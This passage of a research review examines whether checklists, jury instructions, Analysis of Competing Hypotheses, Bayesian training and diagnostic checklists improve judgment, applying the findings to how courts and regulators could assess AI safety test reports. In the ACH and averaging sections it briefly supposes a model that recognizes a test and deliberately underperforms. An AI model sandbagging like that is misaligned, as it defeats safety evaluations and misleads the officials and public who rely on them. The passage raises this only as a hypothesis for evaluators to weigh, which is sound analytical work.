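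None of the cues changed anyone's judgment of guilt. Similarly, in *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse*, mock jurors rated testimony based on research above testimony about a named syndrome, and both above a control version, but their verdicts did not consistently follow those ratings. (They also rated the syndrome testimony too highly, since it rested on clinical intuition, as the control version did.) An aid that helps people rate evidence more accurately may therefore still leave their decisions unchanged. That may be reasonable in a criminal case, where one study is a small part of the evidence. It would be more worrying if an official noticed that a safety test was badly designed and approved the system anyway.

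People's preferences can also affect their answers. Hans describes an early experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one that found the penalty deters crime and one that did not. Each side found the study that agreed with it more convincing. Another study found the same tendency in law students and state judges. Preferences could easily influence answers to a question such as "Was the method adequate?", and many jurors and officials will already have opinions about AI companies.

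### More doubt or better judgment

The most obvious way for a trial to point out flaws in expert evidence is through an expert for the other side. Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera tested this in a 2008 experiment that Hans summarizes. Community members read a case in which the defense expert's evidence was of either high or low quality, and some of them also heard from an opposing expert. The jurors could distinguish somewhat between high- and low-quality evidence, but the opposing expert did not help them. Those who heard the opposing expert were more skeptical of expert testimony in general, even when the defense expert's evidence was good.

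Hans contrasts this with later experiments in which an opposing expert countered the prosecution's evidence. In one, a defense expert neutralized the prosecution's evidence by saying that the crime scene fingerprint was too poor for a definite judgment, or that it excluded the defendant. An expert who talked about methods and error rates had less effect. In another, a defense witness weakened the impact of a firearms examiner by describing research on the limits of such examinations. To tell whether such experts make jurors more sensitive to the quality of evidence or only more skeptical, researchers have to test them against strong evidence too, as Levett and Kovera did.

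The eyewitness instructions that New Jersey adopted in 2012 are closer to a checklist. Judges there tell jurors about factors that can make an identification unreliable, such as poor lighting, stress and the way police ran the lineup. In an experiment that Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson published in 2015, 335 mock jurors watched a murder trial in which the identification was either weak or strong. Jurors who heard a standard instruction were more than twice as likely to convict as those who heard the New Jersey one. The New Jersey instruction reduced trust in the strong identification as much as in the weak one, so it made jurors more skeptical but no better at telling the two apart. It may still prevent some wrongful convictions, and criminal courts deliberately accept some wrong acquittals for that purpose. A regulator who wrongly rejects sound safety claims can't justify those errors in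 the same way.

A short video did better in *Improving Juror Assessments of Forensic Testimony and Its Effects on Decision-Making* (LaBat, Goldfarb and colleagues, 2023), a study of 641 adults eligible for jury service. Some watched the video before a mock trial with testimony about fingerprints or similar marks. The video lasts about four and a half minutes, according to FIU News' *Juries that don't understand forensic science can send innocent people to prison*. A narrator explains how examiners compare such prints and which statements Department of Justice guidelines allow or forbid them to make. In the low-quality version of the testimony, the expert broke three of those guidelines.

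Jurors who had not seen the video rated the low-quality and high-quality experts about the same. Those who had seen it rated the low-quality expert lower. LaBat and colleagues conclude that the video made jurors more sensitive to the expert's quality without making them skeptical. Special jury instructions had no effect. Verdicts and ratings of the print evidence itself did not change.

The video most likely worked because it taught jurors how to recognize a bad answer. Jurors who know that experts shouldn't claim too much certainty can notice when one does so in testimony. The New Jersey instruction only tells jurors what to consider, so they still have to work out how much a dim street or a badly run lineup matters. But the experiment also favored the video, because the low-quality expert broke the same rules the video explained. A video about overstated conclusions might not help jurors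 notice a badly designed study.

Hans describes a Federal Judicial Center video that teaches jurors how patents work. A small study found that it greatly increased their knowledge, but some patent lawyers objected that it presented the patent office's point of view. A video like it could explain which conclusions AI safety tests can support, but courts would have to agree on who should make it, and AI companies and the people suing them would surely have similar complaints.

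Cross-examination has produced mixed results. In a 1999 experiment, it did not make university students more sensitive to the quality of an expert's evidence. *Individual versus group decision making* reports that a cross-examination exposing the flaws in a weak study did improve mock jurors' sensitivity, partly by making their deliberations more productive. The paper suggests that some earlier experiments found no benefit because their jurors never deliberated.

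Part of the checklist's benefit may come from discussion, which would fit the DNA experiment, where the checklist had no visible effect until jurors had talked. Judges usually read bench cards alone, as do officials with a list of questions about a safety report. If discussion does help, an agency might gain more by having several people answer the questions separately and then compare their answers. However, the rise in the prosecutor's fallacy suggests that discussion can also spread mistakes.

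### A list written for one dispute

The DNA checklist had advantages that a general bench card for AI evidence lacks. The researchers adapted it from a published list for older DNA methods, and they knew what the experts would disagree about because Kaye had written the disagreement into the script. They could put the disputed calculation in the fourth question and the two possible answers, 6 and 57, in the sixth. Even so, the gain was at most modest.

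Whoever writes a bench card has to do so before knowing the case. They can include the question "Did the tests cover the relevant conditions?" but can't say which conditions are in dispute or what each side's answer implies. Disagreements about AI may also differ in kind from the one between the DNA experts, who accepted the same match and differed over one correction to a number. Experts on an AI system may disagree about whether a test measures the right thing, and then no pair of figures would sum up the choice.

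Courts could have specialists write a list for each case. In a lawsuit over a chatbot's safety testing, the experts for both sides might agree that the jury should decide first whether the company tested the version the public used, and then whether the tests included conversations as long as the ones that allegedly caused harm. If the answer to either question was no, the jury would know that the test results had little bearing on the case. An agency reviewing a developer's report could have independent specialists write a similar list. Courts and agencies would still need experts, because writing these lists takes time and expertise.

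The questions also have to be clear. Hans describes a trial over polluted groundwater in which the jurors did not understand one of the questions on the verdict form. They asked the judge, whose explanation was confusing, so they guessed at the meaning and gave inconsistent answers, and their decision was overturned. Some lawyers object that a checklist can steer jurors toward a conclusion. Dann and colleagues think courts can manage that risk, and they recommend checklists to judges and lawyers despite their mixed results. Hans is also positive, and suggests studying whether the verdict form could guide a jury's discussion.

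A checklist written by people who know the dispute can still miss what worries jurors. Jurors in the DNA experiment asked experts 49 questions, and the largest group, ten, concerned the FBI's database of samples, which the checklist does not mention. About a quarter of jurors thought it at least somewhat likely that the DNA evidence was contaminated, though neither side had suggested it. Dann and colleagues advise whoever presents DNA evidence to consider what information would resolve that concern. For AI evidence, it would make sense to collect jurors' or officials' questions about a claim before writing the checklist.

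## Experiments with intelligence analysts

The jurors in the DNA experiment were free to ignore their checklist, and no jury finished it. Intelligence analysts take courses on how to use their aids, and some researchers have required them to use one. Like an official reading a safety report, analysts often have to judge claims from sources they can't check.

Structured analytic techniques break an analyst's reasoning into explicit steps. U.S. intelligence agencies treated them as optional until after two failures. The agencies did not prevent the attacks of September 11, 2001, and in 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly because of claims about biological weapons that an informant code-named Curveball had invented. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) recount in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* that reviews of the agencies led to reforms meant to reduce bias in analysts'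 judgments. A 2004 law required U.S. agencies to use the techniques, and Britain and other Western countries made similar reforms.

Agencies mostly chose techniques that looked sensible, and assumed that an imperfect technique was better than none. RAND, a research organization, found that the agencies had made little effort to learn whether the techniques improved analysis. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006), Air Force sergeant Robert Folker compared a structured method with less formal approaches in a January 2000 paper and found that the structured method had significant advantages.

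The reforms also produced something close to a checklist for judging finished reports. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, describe a U.S. directive that sets standards for good analysis and an ombudsman who monitors the quality of reports. They identify three assumptions behind the directive: people can apply the standards consistently, the standards capture the main elements of good reasoning, and good reasoning leads to more accurate judgments. A regulator who scored AI safety reports against a template would make the same assumptions, and high agreement among the scorers would support only the first assumption.

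*Help improve reasoning evaluation in intelligence*, a post from a research group, argues that rating scales for reasoning can be ambiguous and too detailed for raters to separate good reports from bad ones quickly. The group proposes that raters look only for particular types of flaw. This is easier, but because it gives no credit for strengths, it could make raters more skeptical without making them better at telling good reasoning from bad.

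### How ACH works

The best-known technique is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. It has eight steps:

1. List all the possible hypotheses.
2. List the significant evidence.
3. Make a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. Working along each row, rate how consistent the evidence is with each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).
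4. Remove evidence that does not help to separate the hypotheses.
5. Add up the negative ratings in each column. The hypothesis with the total closest to zero is the most likely.
6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few critical pieces of evidence had a different interpretation.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. Name future signs that would support or undermine them.

The third and fourth steps could help with an AI claim. Suppose a company reports that its model showed no dangerous ability in a test. The columns of the table could list three explanations: the model lacks the ability, the testers failed to bring it out, or the model recognized the test and held back. An official would expect a low score in all three cases, and filling in that row would show the official that the score alone does little to distinguish them.

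The fifth step is harder to defend, because it throws away all the evidence in favor of a hypothesis. Mandel and colleagues give this example:

| Hypothesis | Ratings of five pieces of evidence | Sum of negative ratings |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, −2 | −2 |
| B | 0, 0, 1, 0, −1 | −1 |

ACH ranks B first, although four of the five pieces strongly support A and only one supports B at all.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, uses all five. It requires an estimate of how likely each piece of evidence would be if each hypothesis were true. Suppose a rating of 2 means 90% likely, 1 means 70%, 0 means 50%, −1 means 30% and −2 means 10%. If the pieces are independent, the chance of seeing all five is

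under A: 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 0.066

under B: 0.5³ × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.026

If A and B were equally likely at the start, A is now 2.5 times as likely as B. If one of them must be true, the probability of A is 71%.

B would be more likely than A only if the last piece of evidence had less than a 4% chance of turning up under A. But an analyst would enter −2 whether that chance was 10% or 1%, so the total can't reflect the difference.

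Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule comes from a misuse of the philosopher Karl Popper's ideas about falsification. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, however many white ones people have seen. In intelligence analysis, a single piece of evidence seldom rules out a hypothesis. One counterexample does refute an AI claim such as "The model never gives instructions for making a nerve agent," but a reader usually has to weigh the evidence on both sides of a claim such as "The model is safe enough for this use."

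The totals also depend on how readily an analyst scores evidence −2 rather than −1. Suppose three analysts agree that five pieces of evidence count mildly against A, while three other pieces count more heavily against B. All three give A a total of −5. The analyst who is quickest to use −2 gives B a total of −6 and prefers A. The one who is slowest gives B −3 and prefers B, and the third gives B −5 and sees a tie. (The example comes from Mandel and colleagues, who state the two preferences the wrong way round, but their point holds.) So ACH can make people disagree even when they read the evidence in nearly the same way.

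### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organization, who had averaged 14 months in the job. Half were randomly assigned to take a half-day ACH course and then use the method on a problem. The other half used whatever approach they liked and took the course afterwards. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examines the analysts' written work from the same experiment, so the two papers are not separate tests.

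The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They learned each tribe's share of the population: Acanda 5%, Bango 20%, Conda 30% and Dengo 45%. They also learned how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe, and which of these characteristics the man had. By Bayes' theorem, the man is most likely a Conda (46%), followed by Dengo (31%), Bango (15%) and Acanda (8%). This calculation treats the characteristics as independent, and nothing in the analysts' notes suggested that they thought the characteristics were related.

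The choice between Conda and Dengo depends on small differences in the evidence. Ten of the 12 characteristics are equally common in both tribes or cancel out. The man also wears traditional clothing and does not have fair skin, each of which is true of 60% of the Conda and 40% of the Dengo. Together, these two characteristics favor Conda by 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1. Because the Dengo tribe is 1.5 times as large, the final odds are 1.5 to 1 for Conda. In an ACH table, 60% and 40% could easily get the same rating.

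The tribes' sizes, or base rates, matter even more, but ACH has no step for them. Someone who weighed all 12 characteristics perfectly but ignored the base rates would choose Acanda, the smallest tribe.

| Measure | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the four probabilities | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 1) | 1.77 | 1.54 |
| Chose the correct tribe | 36% | 33% |
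| Used the base rates | 12% | 52% |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the evidence | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Final answer matched the analyst's own working | 64% | 100% |

Only the last three differences are statistically significant. The 100% in the bottom row covers the 16 analysts without ACH whose working was clear enough to check. Both groups did poorly. Random numbers would have produced an average error of 0.33, and guessing would have identified the right tribe 25% of the time.

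Mandel and colleagues conclude that ACH can make intelligence assessments worse. The experiment is stronger evidence against a large benefit than for harm. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in error runs from 0.02 in favor of ACH to 0.11 against it, so ACH might have reduced the average error by about a tenth at best or increased it by as much as half. The groups also hardly differed in how well they ranked the tribes, which defenders would say is the purpose of ACH.

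The four probabilities added up to far more than 100% in both groups. People often make this mistake when they judge several possibilities one at a time, and psychologists call it the unpacking effect. When the same analysts judged how likely the man was to come from a friendly tribe and how likely from a hostile one, their two answers added up to about 100%. Analysts with ACH seemed somewhat more prone to the unpacking effect. Inflated totals accounted for 73% of their error, significantly more than the 50% for analysts without it.

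ACH users were much better than the other analysts at judging which information was useful. The researchers compared each analyst's ratings with how much knowing each characteristic would improve the chance of picking the right tribe. The improvement is plausible because ACH makes people compare every piece of evidence with every hypothesis. However, ACH users who rated the evidence well were hardly more accurate than those who rated it badly, while among analysts without ACH, better ratings went with better accuracy. With 25 people in each group, that contrast could easily be chance, and Mandel and colleagues say it should be replicated. Still, the overall pattern resembles Dawes's description of doctors who coded biopsies well and then combined the codes badly.

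The faulty scoring rule can't be the main reason ACH failed to help, because most analysts didn't follow it. Only five of the 25 relied solely on evidence against each hypothesis, as their training required, while 19 counted evidence on both sides. One analyst applied the ratings consistently across the evidence. Dhami and colleagues also cite a 2007 study in which army intelligence officers resisted using ACH after training and repeated instructions. Neglect of the base rates, which the method gives analysts no reason to consider, better explains some of the errors.

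Most of the analysts without ACH also structured their work. Twenty of the 25 reorganized the information for themselves, and 14 drew a table laid out as in ACH. The experiment therefore compared a prescribed procedure with procedures that analysts largely invented. The results may be of little use for predicting how a structured procedure would affect judges or officials who would otherwise read a report from start to finish and go with their impression.

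### Other tests of ACH

Researchers have run only about half a dozen experiments on analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), and members of one group ran several of them. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, compared ACH with a procedure that breaks Bayes' theorem into steps. Neither made people's probability estimates more accurate, and ACH made those estimates less coherent, meaning they broke the rules of probability more.

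Neither procedure helped people handle overlapping evidence. ACH users tended to treat two perfectly correlated pieces of evidence as independent, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. An official could make the same mistake with a safety report by entering "passed the company's tests" and "received a low risk rating" on separate rows, even though the rating was based on the tests.

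Critics of these experiments could object that real evidence rarely comes with exact percentages. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) therefore used vaguer evidence in an online experiment with 227 Canadian university graduates. Participants judged whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. In one case, a background check said the suspect was "likely" a street artist and an informant of unknown reliability agreed, but a "completely reliable" informant said he was a gang member. Half of the participants used ACH, with scoring modeled on a common software version.

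These cases had no correct answers, so the experiment could measure only coherence. Before seeing any cases, participants said what probability they attached to each phrase, such as "likely" or "completely reliable". The researchers then applied Bayes' theorem to each person's own numbers to calculate how likely each hypothesis was. Participants agreed with the calculation about which hypothesis was more likely only 65% of the time, and ACH made no difference.

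ACH also did not make people more consistent. Each case had a mirror image, with the same evidence pointing the other way, so a consistent person would reverse the two probabilities. ACH users missed an exact reversal by 22 points on average, compared with 18 points for the others. That difference falls just short of statistical significance, but it does not support the common belief that a fixed procedure makes judgment more reliable. Evidence that ACH users themselves rated as useless, no better than a coin toss, still had about a third of the effect of evidence they considered certain. The experiment's main weakness is that participants got only a one-slide introduction to ACH and instructions as they went along. A full course might have produced better results.

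ACH is meant to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes, but studies of this effect are not much more encouraging. Karvetski and Mandel report that Martha Whitesmith found in 2019 that ACH did not reduce the bias or stop people from being swayed by the order in which evidence arrived. In 2008 Paul Lehner and colleagues found that ACH reduced the bias in people with no experience of intelligence work but not in experienced analysts, who showed less of it to begin with. This is the most hopeful result for non-experts, but only 24 people took part, divided among four conditions, and some members of the comparison group may have known and used ACH. Lehner and colleagues also measured bias rather than accuracy, and ACH did not make participants more willing to switch hypotheses.

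A larger experiment with law students found no benefit from ACH. In 2020 Enide Maegherman and colleagues gave 191 students a scenario about a suspect. Some learned ACH, and the rest only read about cognitive bias. Both groups chose more questions that could clear the suspect than questions that could incriminate him, and ratings of his guilt did not differ between the groups. Only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the table.

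The layout of the table may also matter. In an experiment with 161 people at a British university, participants who saw the hypotheses in rows and the evidence in columns were less likely to rely only on supporting evidence. The usual ACH layout, with hypotheses in columns, had no such benefit. Swapping the rows and columns takes little effort, so anyone designing a form for judges could test both versions.

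Confirmation bias may also be less common among analysts than the designers of ACH feared. Researchers gave 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets tasks that could reveal how they used evidence. Two-thirds weighed both supporting and contrary evidence, 19% relied on supporting evidence and 15% on contrary evidence. Nearly everyone who weighed both sides changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed. Only three of the nine people who relied on contrary evidence did, although ACH prescribes that strategy. All the participants saw the evidence in an ACH-style table, so unaided analysts might be more biased.

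These experiments provide little evidence about whether ACH makes people overconfident. Lehner and colleagues recorded confidence, but used it to measure bias. In the graffiti experiment, people were too cautious. The probabilities implied by their own readings of the evidence were on average 33 points away from 50%, but the probabilities they gave, after the researchers adjusted them to add up to 100%, were only 13 points away. ACH users were no better at avoiding this mistake. A 2014 study by Mandel and Alan Barnes found that real intelligence forecasts were also underconfident, so an aid that made such forecasters more doubtful would worsen their calibration.

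### The case for structured techniques

The British and Canadian experiments considerably weaken an earlier favorable assessment of ACH. In a 2017 review of 12 techniques, Stephen Coulthart concluded that ACH was effective and had a "highly credible evidence base". Mandel and colleagues quote this conclusion but object that the studies were small, that some lacked suitable comparison groups, and that almost none measured accuracy.

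A better defense of ACH is that the experimental tasks were artificial. The analysts in the tribe experiment received four ready-made hypotheses and 12 exact statistics on a topic they knew nothing about. Real analysts have to think of the hypotheses themselves and search through large amounts of material that may be false. Mandel and colleagues reply that they see no reason for ACH to help with messy problems if it doesn't help with simple ones. That is a fair challenge to agencies that require ACH, but it isn't evidence that ACH fails on messy problems. A list can be more useful when analysts have more to remember. In the tribe experiment, 92% of analysts with ACH identified all 12 pieces of evidence, compared with 68% of the others, and the gap might be larger with a 200-page file.

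Some defenders value the techniques for making reasoning visible. Gustafson argues in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* that they force analysts to spell out their reasoning, challenge assumptions and examine alternatives. Heuer's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* recommends ACH for controversial issues because it leaves an "audit trail" of what analysts considered and how they reached their judgment. In a 2009 lecture, he argued that researchers should assess such techniques by the quality of the analysis, because accuracy is hard to establish when the answer is only a probability.

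A written record of an official's reasoning would be valuable to a court or regulator, provided it was accurate. An expert reading the official's table could notice that a row was missing, even if the official had not. In the tribe experiment, however, nine of the 25 analysts who used ACH reached a conclusion that did not match their revised table, so a reviewer would have learned little from those tables about why the analysts decided as they did.

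Other researchers have tried looser structure. *User-Centered Design and Experimentation to Develop Effective Software for Evidence-Based Reasoning* (Stromer-Galley, Rossini and colleagues, 2018) describes TRACE, a project to build reasoning software around what analysts need. The team found that light structure worked better than rigid structure. In a later online experiment, they compared unaided reasoning, a technique with steps in a fixed order, and a flexible version of TRACE. The flexible version produced the best reasoning. However, the fixed technique was not ACH, because it had no table and counted supporting evidence. The participants were members of the public with degrees, and better reasoning does not necessarily mean more accurate judgments.

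Professional analysts took part in a large trial of another platform, on which groups reason together and draft reports. *Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* compares reports from the platform with reports that analysts wrote using their organizations' normal methods. The platform combined group work with a new technique called Contending Analyses, so either could explain an improvement. This trial also measured how well reasoned the reports were, and a well-reasoned report can still be wrong. Even so, for an agency that reviews safety reports in teams, both projects are more relevant than an experiment in which people fill in a table alone.

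### Training in Bayesian reasoning

Brief training has had better results than ACH, though on a narrower kind of problem. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, Mandel (2015) gave 43 analysts a set of probability problems before a short lesson and a comparable set immediately after it. The lesson taught them to draw trees of whole numbers instead of working with percentages.

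A judge could use such a tree to interpret the result of an AI test. Suppose 20 of 100 models have a dangerous ability. The test flags 16 of them, but it also flags 8 of the 80 models that lack the ability. Of the 24 flagged models, 16 have the ability, so the chance that a flagged model is dangerous is two in three. Many people would say 80%, because the test catches 80% of dangerous models.

After the lesson, the analysts' probabilities were more coherent and closer to what Bayes' theorem gives. The share of analysts who consistently chose the hypothesis they had rated more probable, across all eight problems, rose from 53% to 83%. Some of the gain may have come from practice, since the same people did both sets of problems, and the experiment doesn't show whether it lasted beyond the session.

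The lesson worked but the step-by-step Bayesian procedure of Karvetski and colleagues did not, so using Bayes' theorem is not enough by itself. The lesson may have worked better because its trees showed analysts how the numbers fit together, while the procedure asked for a series of separate judgments. The two experiments also used different tasks and measures. Both methods require someone to supply the starting numbers, but for most AI safety claims, nobody knows what share of models have a given dangerous ability or how often a test misses it.

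### Correcting and averaging probabilities

Researchers can also improve judgments after people have made them, most simply by correcting probabilities that don't add up to 100%. If an analyst gives four hypotheses 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the total is 120%, and subtracting 5 points from each brings it to 100%. When Mandel and colleagues made this kind of correction in the tribe experiment, the average error fell from 0.23 to 0.15. Dividing each probability by the total instead brought the error down to 0.13. After the correction, the analysts with and without ACH were about equally accurate.

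These numbers are less impressive than they look, because the same correction also reduced the error of random numbers by about a third, from 0.33 to 0.21. The correction removes the excess but adds no information about which tribe is more likely. An analyst who knew nothing and gave each tribe 25% would have had an error of 0.135, about the same as the average analyst after correction.

When the researchers corrected all 50 analysts' probabilities and then averaged them, the error fell further, to 0.09, or 61% below the original figure. Averaging also reduced the error of random numbers, because high and low guesses cancel out. But it made the analysts' ranking of the tribes steadily more accurate, which it did not do for random numbers. The analysts therefore had some knowledge that individual mistakes had hidden. Most of the reduction in error came from the first few analysts, and adding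 a fourth or later one made no significant difference.

Here too, a simple method would have done nearly as well as fifty analysts with a statistician. Someone who ignored all 12 characteristics and repeated the tribes' base rates, which were printed in the question, would have had an error of 0.095. About half of the analysts without ACH and nearly all of those with it did not use the base rates, so a reminder to start from them might have helped more than anything else on a checklist.

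Karvetski and colleagues also found large gains from correction and averaging in the experiment where neither ACH nor the Bayesian procedure improved accuracy. Averages of people's judgments were more accurate before those people used ACH than afterwards, and this loss of accuracy grew as more people's judgments were averaged. This may be because people who follow the same procedure make the same mistakes, which averaging can't remove.

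The evidence from real intelligence work is less clear. In a 2018 study, Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner compared a classified U.S. prediction market, which pools analysts' forecasts, with the agencies' ordinary reports. The market's forecasts were substantially more accurate. But the reports often gave no numbers, so the researchers asked readers to estimate the probability each report implied. After reading the reports, these readers also made their own forecasts, which were marginally more accurate than the market's. The reports may therefore have been more informative than the comparison suggested, and the readers may have put their own opinions into the estimates.

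An agency could apply averaging to a safety claim with little effort. Three officials would read the report separately, and each would assign a probability to three possibilities: the model lacks the dangerous ability, the testers failed to bring it out, or the model deliberately underperformed. Someone would then adjust each official's probabilities to add up to 100% and average them across the three officials. Large differences between officials would also show which questions to put to an expert.

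## Experiments with diagnostic checklists in medicine

Unlike surgical checklists, diagnostic checklists help a doctor decide what is wrong with a patient. Researchers can usually test them on cases in which specialists have already settled the diagnosis, so accuracy is easier to measure than in intelligence work.

The U.S. Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) divides diagnostic checklists into two kinds. Content checklists provide knowledge about the case, such as the possible causes of a symptom or the features to check on a heart tracing. The other kind is meant to improve the doctor's reasoning. Its main example is the debiasing checklist, which consists of general questions such as "What else could this be?" For an AI safety claim, "Did the model recognize that it was in a test?" would be a content item, and "What if the opposite is true?" would be a debiasing item.

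### A list with or without the right answer

Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (2021), gave 90 fourth-year medical students in Berlin six simulated patients who were short of breath. The students watched a short video of each patient and could order any of 30 tests, such as a chest X-ray, before giving a diagnosis.

The researchers divided the students at random. Thirty had no aid, and 31 wrote down and ranked every diagnosis they considered. The other 29 did the same, but also received a list of 17 possible diagnoses. The list had two versions. One included the right diagnoses for three of the six patients, and the other included those for the remaining three instead.

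| Aid | Correct diagnoses | Average confidence (10 to 100) | Average time per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 59 | 2 min 59 s |
| Writing down own ideas | 53% | 65 | 3 min 28 s |
| List without the right diagnosis | 43% | 68 | 4 min 20 s |
| List with the right diagnosis | 75% | 73 | 3 min 52 s |

After adjustment for case difficulty, a list with the right diagnosis raised accuracy by 23 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11 to 34). A list without it lowered accuracy by 3 points, but the interval runs from 15 points worse to 9 points better, so the harm may not be real. Students did not do significantly better when they wrote down their own ideas.

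The list seems to have worked mainly by bringing the right diagnosis to mind. Students who had to rely on their own ideas wrote down the right diagnosis in 69% of cases, compared with 89% for students who had it on the list. The list did not lead students to order more tests, or more relevant ones.

An incomplete list can therefore still be worth using. Based on the raw figures, students with a list would do as well as students without one if the list contained the right diagnosis for about one patient in five.

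More worryingly, the list raised students' confidence by about 10 points after adjustment, whether or not it contained the right diagnosis. If the confidence scale is read as a percentage, students without an aid were overconfident by 10 points, and students whose list lacked the answer were overconfident by 25. The researchers had told students that the list might not include the right diagnosis, so a similar warning on a bench card might not prevent overconfidence either.

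### General questions

O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested a debiasing checklist called SLOW. The letters stand for four prompts: ask whether you are sure and why, look for what the data lack, consider the opposite, and consider the worst case. Medical students and doctors, mostly from Britain and Ireland, solved ten written cases online, each designed to trigger a particular bias.

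People who used SLOW got 2.8 cases right on average, and people without it got 3.1. The trial was much smaller than planned, with only 76 participants left after about three-quarters of the 300 people who started it quit early or gave unusable answers. Those who finished may differ from those who quit. Even so, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.94 cases worse with SLOW to 0.45 better, which makes a large benefit unlikely.

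Participants who used SLOW did not take significantly longer than the others, so some may have clicked through the questions without thinking. Only one participant correctly answered a case about base rates, and the question "Sure about that?" doesn't teach someone how to use them.

O'Sullivan and Schofield also asked 20 students and doctors, most of them using SLOW, to think aloud while solving the cases. Those who used the tool liked it and felt that it made them more careful. Their approval, like that of the jurors who praised note-taking, is weak evidence of better accuracy.

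General questions may work better after a lesson on biases. *Debiasing versus knowledge retrieval checklists to reduce diagnostic error in ECG interpretation* (Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 61 doctors in training, who read 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs), tracings of the heart's electrical activity. One group learned about common biases and used a debiasing checklist, another used a content checklist of ECG features, and a third only reviewed their answers carefully.

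Half of the ECGs came with a trap, such as a note suggesting a plausible but wrong diagnosis. The traps caused many more errors, but neither checklist reduced errors significantly. The debiasing checklist did not help even on the ECGs with traps, although it covered the biases those traps relied on. A doctor who suspects a bias still has to know the right answer to correct the mistake. Across all three groups, the doctors changed only 97 of 1,220 readings when they looked again, and those 97 contained as many errors after the changes as before.

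AHRQ describes another direct comparison, by Shimizu and colleagues, in which medical students diagnosed easy and difficult written cases. A content checklist improved accuracy on the difficult cases, but a debiasing checklist did not. Checklists made the students less accurate on the easy cases. A checklist might likewise make officials less accurate on AI claims they would otherwise judge correctly at once.

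### An improvement in calibration

A 2022 experiment in Rotterdam provides some evidence against the view, which the Berlin experiment might suggest, that checklists mostly inflate confidence. Forty-two first-year general practice residents read nine ECGs without a checklist. Three ECGs were normal, three showed an easily recognized disorder and three showed a harder one. A week later, the residents read the same nine ECGs with either a content checklist or a debiasing checklist, assigned at random.

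| Measure | Without a checklist | With a checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 55% | 63% |
| Average confidence (1 to 10) | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Share of the variation in residents' confidence that went with accuracy | 14% | 40% |

Neither accuracy (p = 0.07) nor confidence changed significantly. However, residents' confidence followed their accuracy more closely, so the more confident residents were more often the ones who had done well. The researchers call this better calibration.

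A correlation between residents' confidence and accuracy is a looser kind of calibration than a match between the two, because it could be perfect even if every resident were 30 points too confident. The researchers also measured the average gap between each resident's confidence and accuracy. It did not change significantly, though they report a trend toward less overconfidence that fell just short of significance. But if a confidence of 5.5 means 55%, the residents as a group were not overconfident to begin with, and they were slightly underconfident at the second reading.

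No group read the ECGs a second time without a checklist, so the checklists may not have caused the improvement. The residents were 45 seconds faster per ECG the second time, which suggests that practice had some effect. Practice could also have given the better residents a clearer sense of which answers they knew.

The sample was also small. The correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.42 to 0.67, but a rough test that treats the two correlations as coming from separate groups suggests that a difference this large would occur by chance about 12% of the time. The correlation was stronger with the debiasing checklist than with the content checklist, but with about 20 residents in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

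Still, the residents did not become more confident, although they had read the same ECGs before and now had a checklist. Their accuracy on the normal ECGs did not fall either, so there is no sign that the checklists made them suspicious of healthy patients. The results may differ from Berlin's because the Berlin list provided answers, while the Rotterdam checklists listed things to examine or reconsider. If so, a bench card with questions should raise confidence less than one with likely faults.

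### The overall record

Al-Khafaji, Townshend and colleagues, in *Checklists to reduce diagnostic error* (2022), found 14 studies that measured whether a checklist improved diagnosis. Seven found an improvement, six did not, and one had mixed results. Four of the five studies that compared the same people before and after the checklist reported an improvement, compared with two of the six randomized trials, which are a stronger design.

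The review also sorted the checklists by content. Five of the seven studies of lists that set out concrete tasks, such as calculating the heart rate, found fewer errors, compared with four of the ten studies of lists aimed at the doctor's thinking. The second group includes lists of possible diagnoses, like the one in Berlin, and some checklists belong to both groups, so this division does not quite match the one between content and debiasing checklists. Matthew Sibbald led four of the five studies that found fewer errors with task lists, so the advantage of such lists is less well established than the count suggests.

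Counting significant results can miss a benefit too small for individual studies to detect. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal, Hooftman and Gunput, 2022) combined 26 studies of reasoning tools and estimated a small improvement in accuracy.

Most of this evidence comes from test cases, and trials with real patients have been less encouraging. AHRQ's *Content-Specific Checklists*, a table of studies, includes a trial in which Ely and Graber gave primary care doctors lists of possible diagnoses and found no significant difference.

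A much larger trial used software to produce the list. In *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses*, Hautz, Marcin and colleagues (2025) studied 1,204 patients in four Swiss emergency departments. During some periods, doctors entered each patient's symptoms into a program that suggested diagnoses, and during others they worked as usual. Over the next 14 days, 18% of patients in each group showed signs of a poor diagnosis, such as a changed diagnosis, an unplanned return to a doctor, or death.

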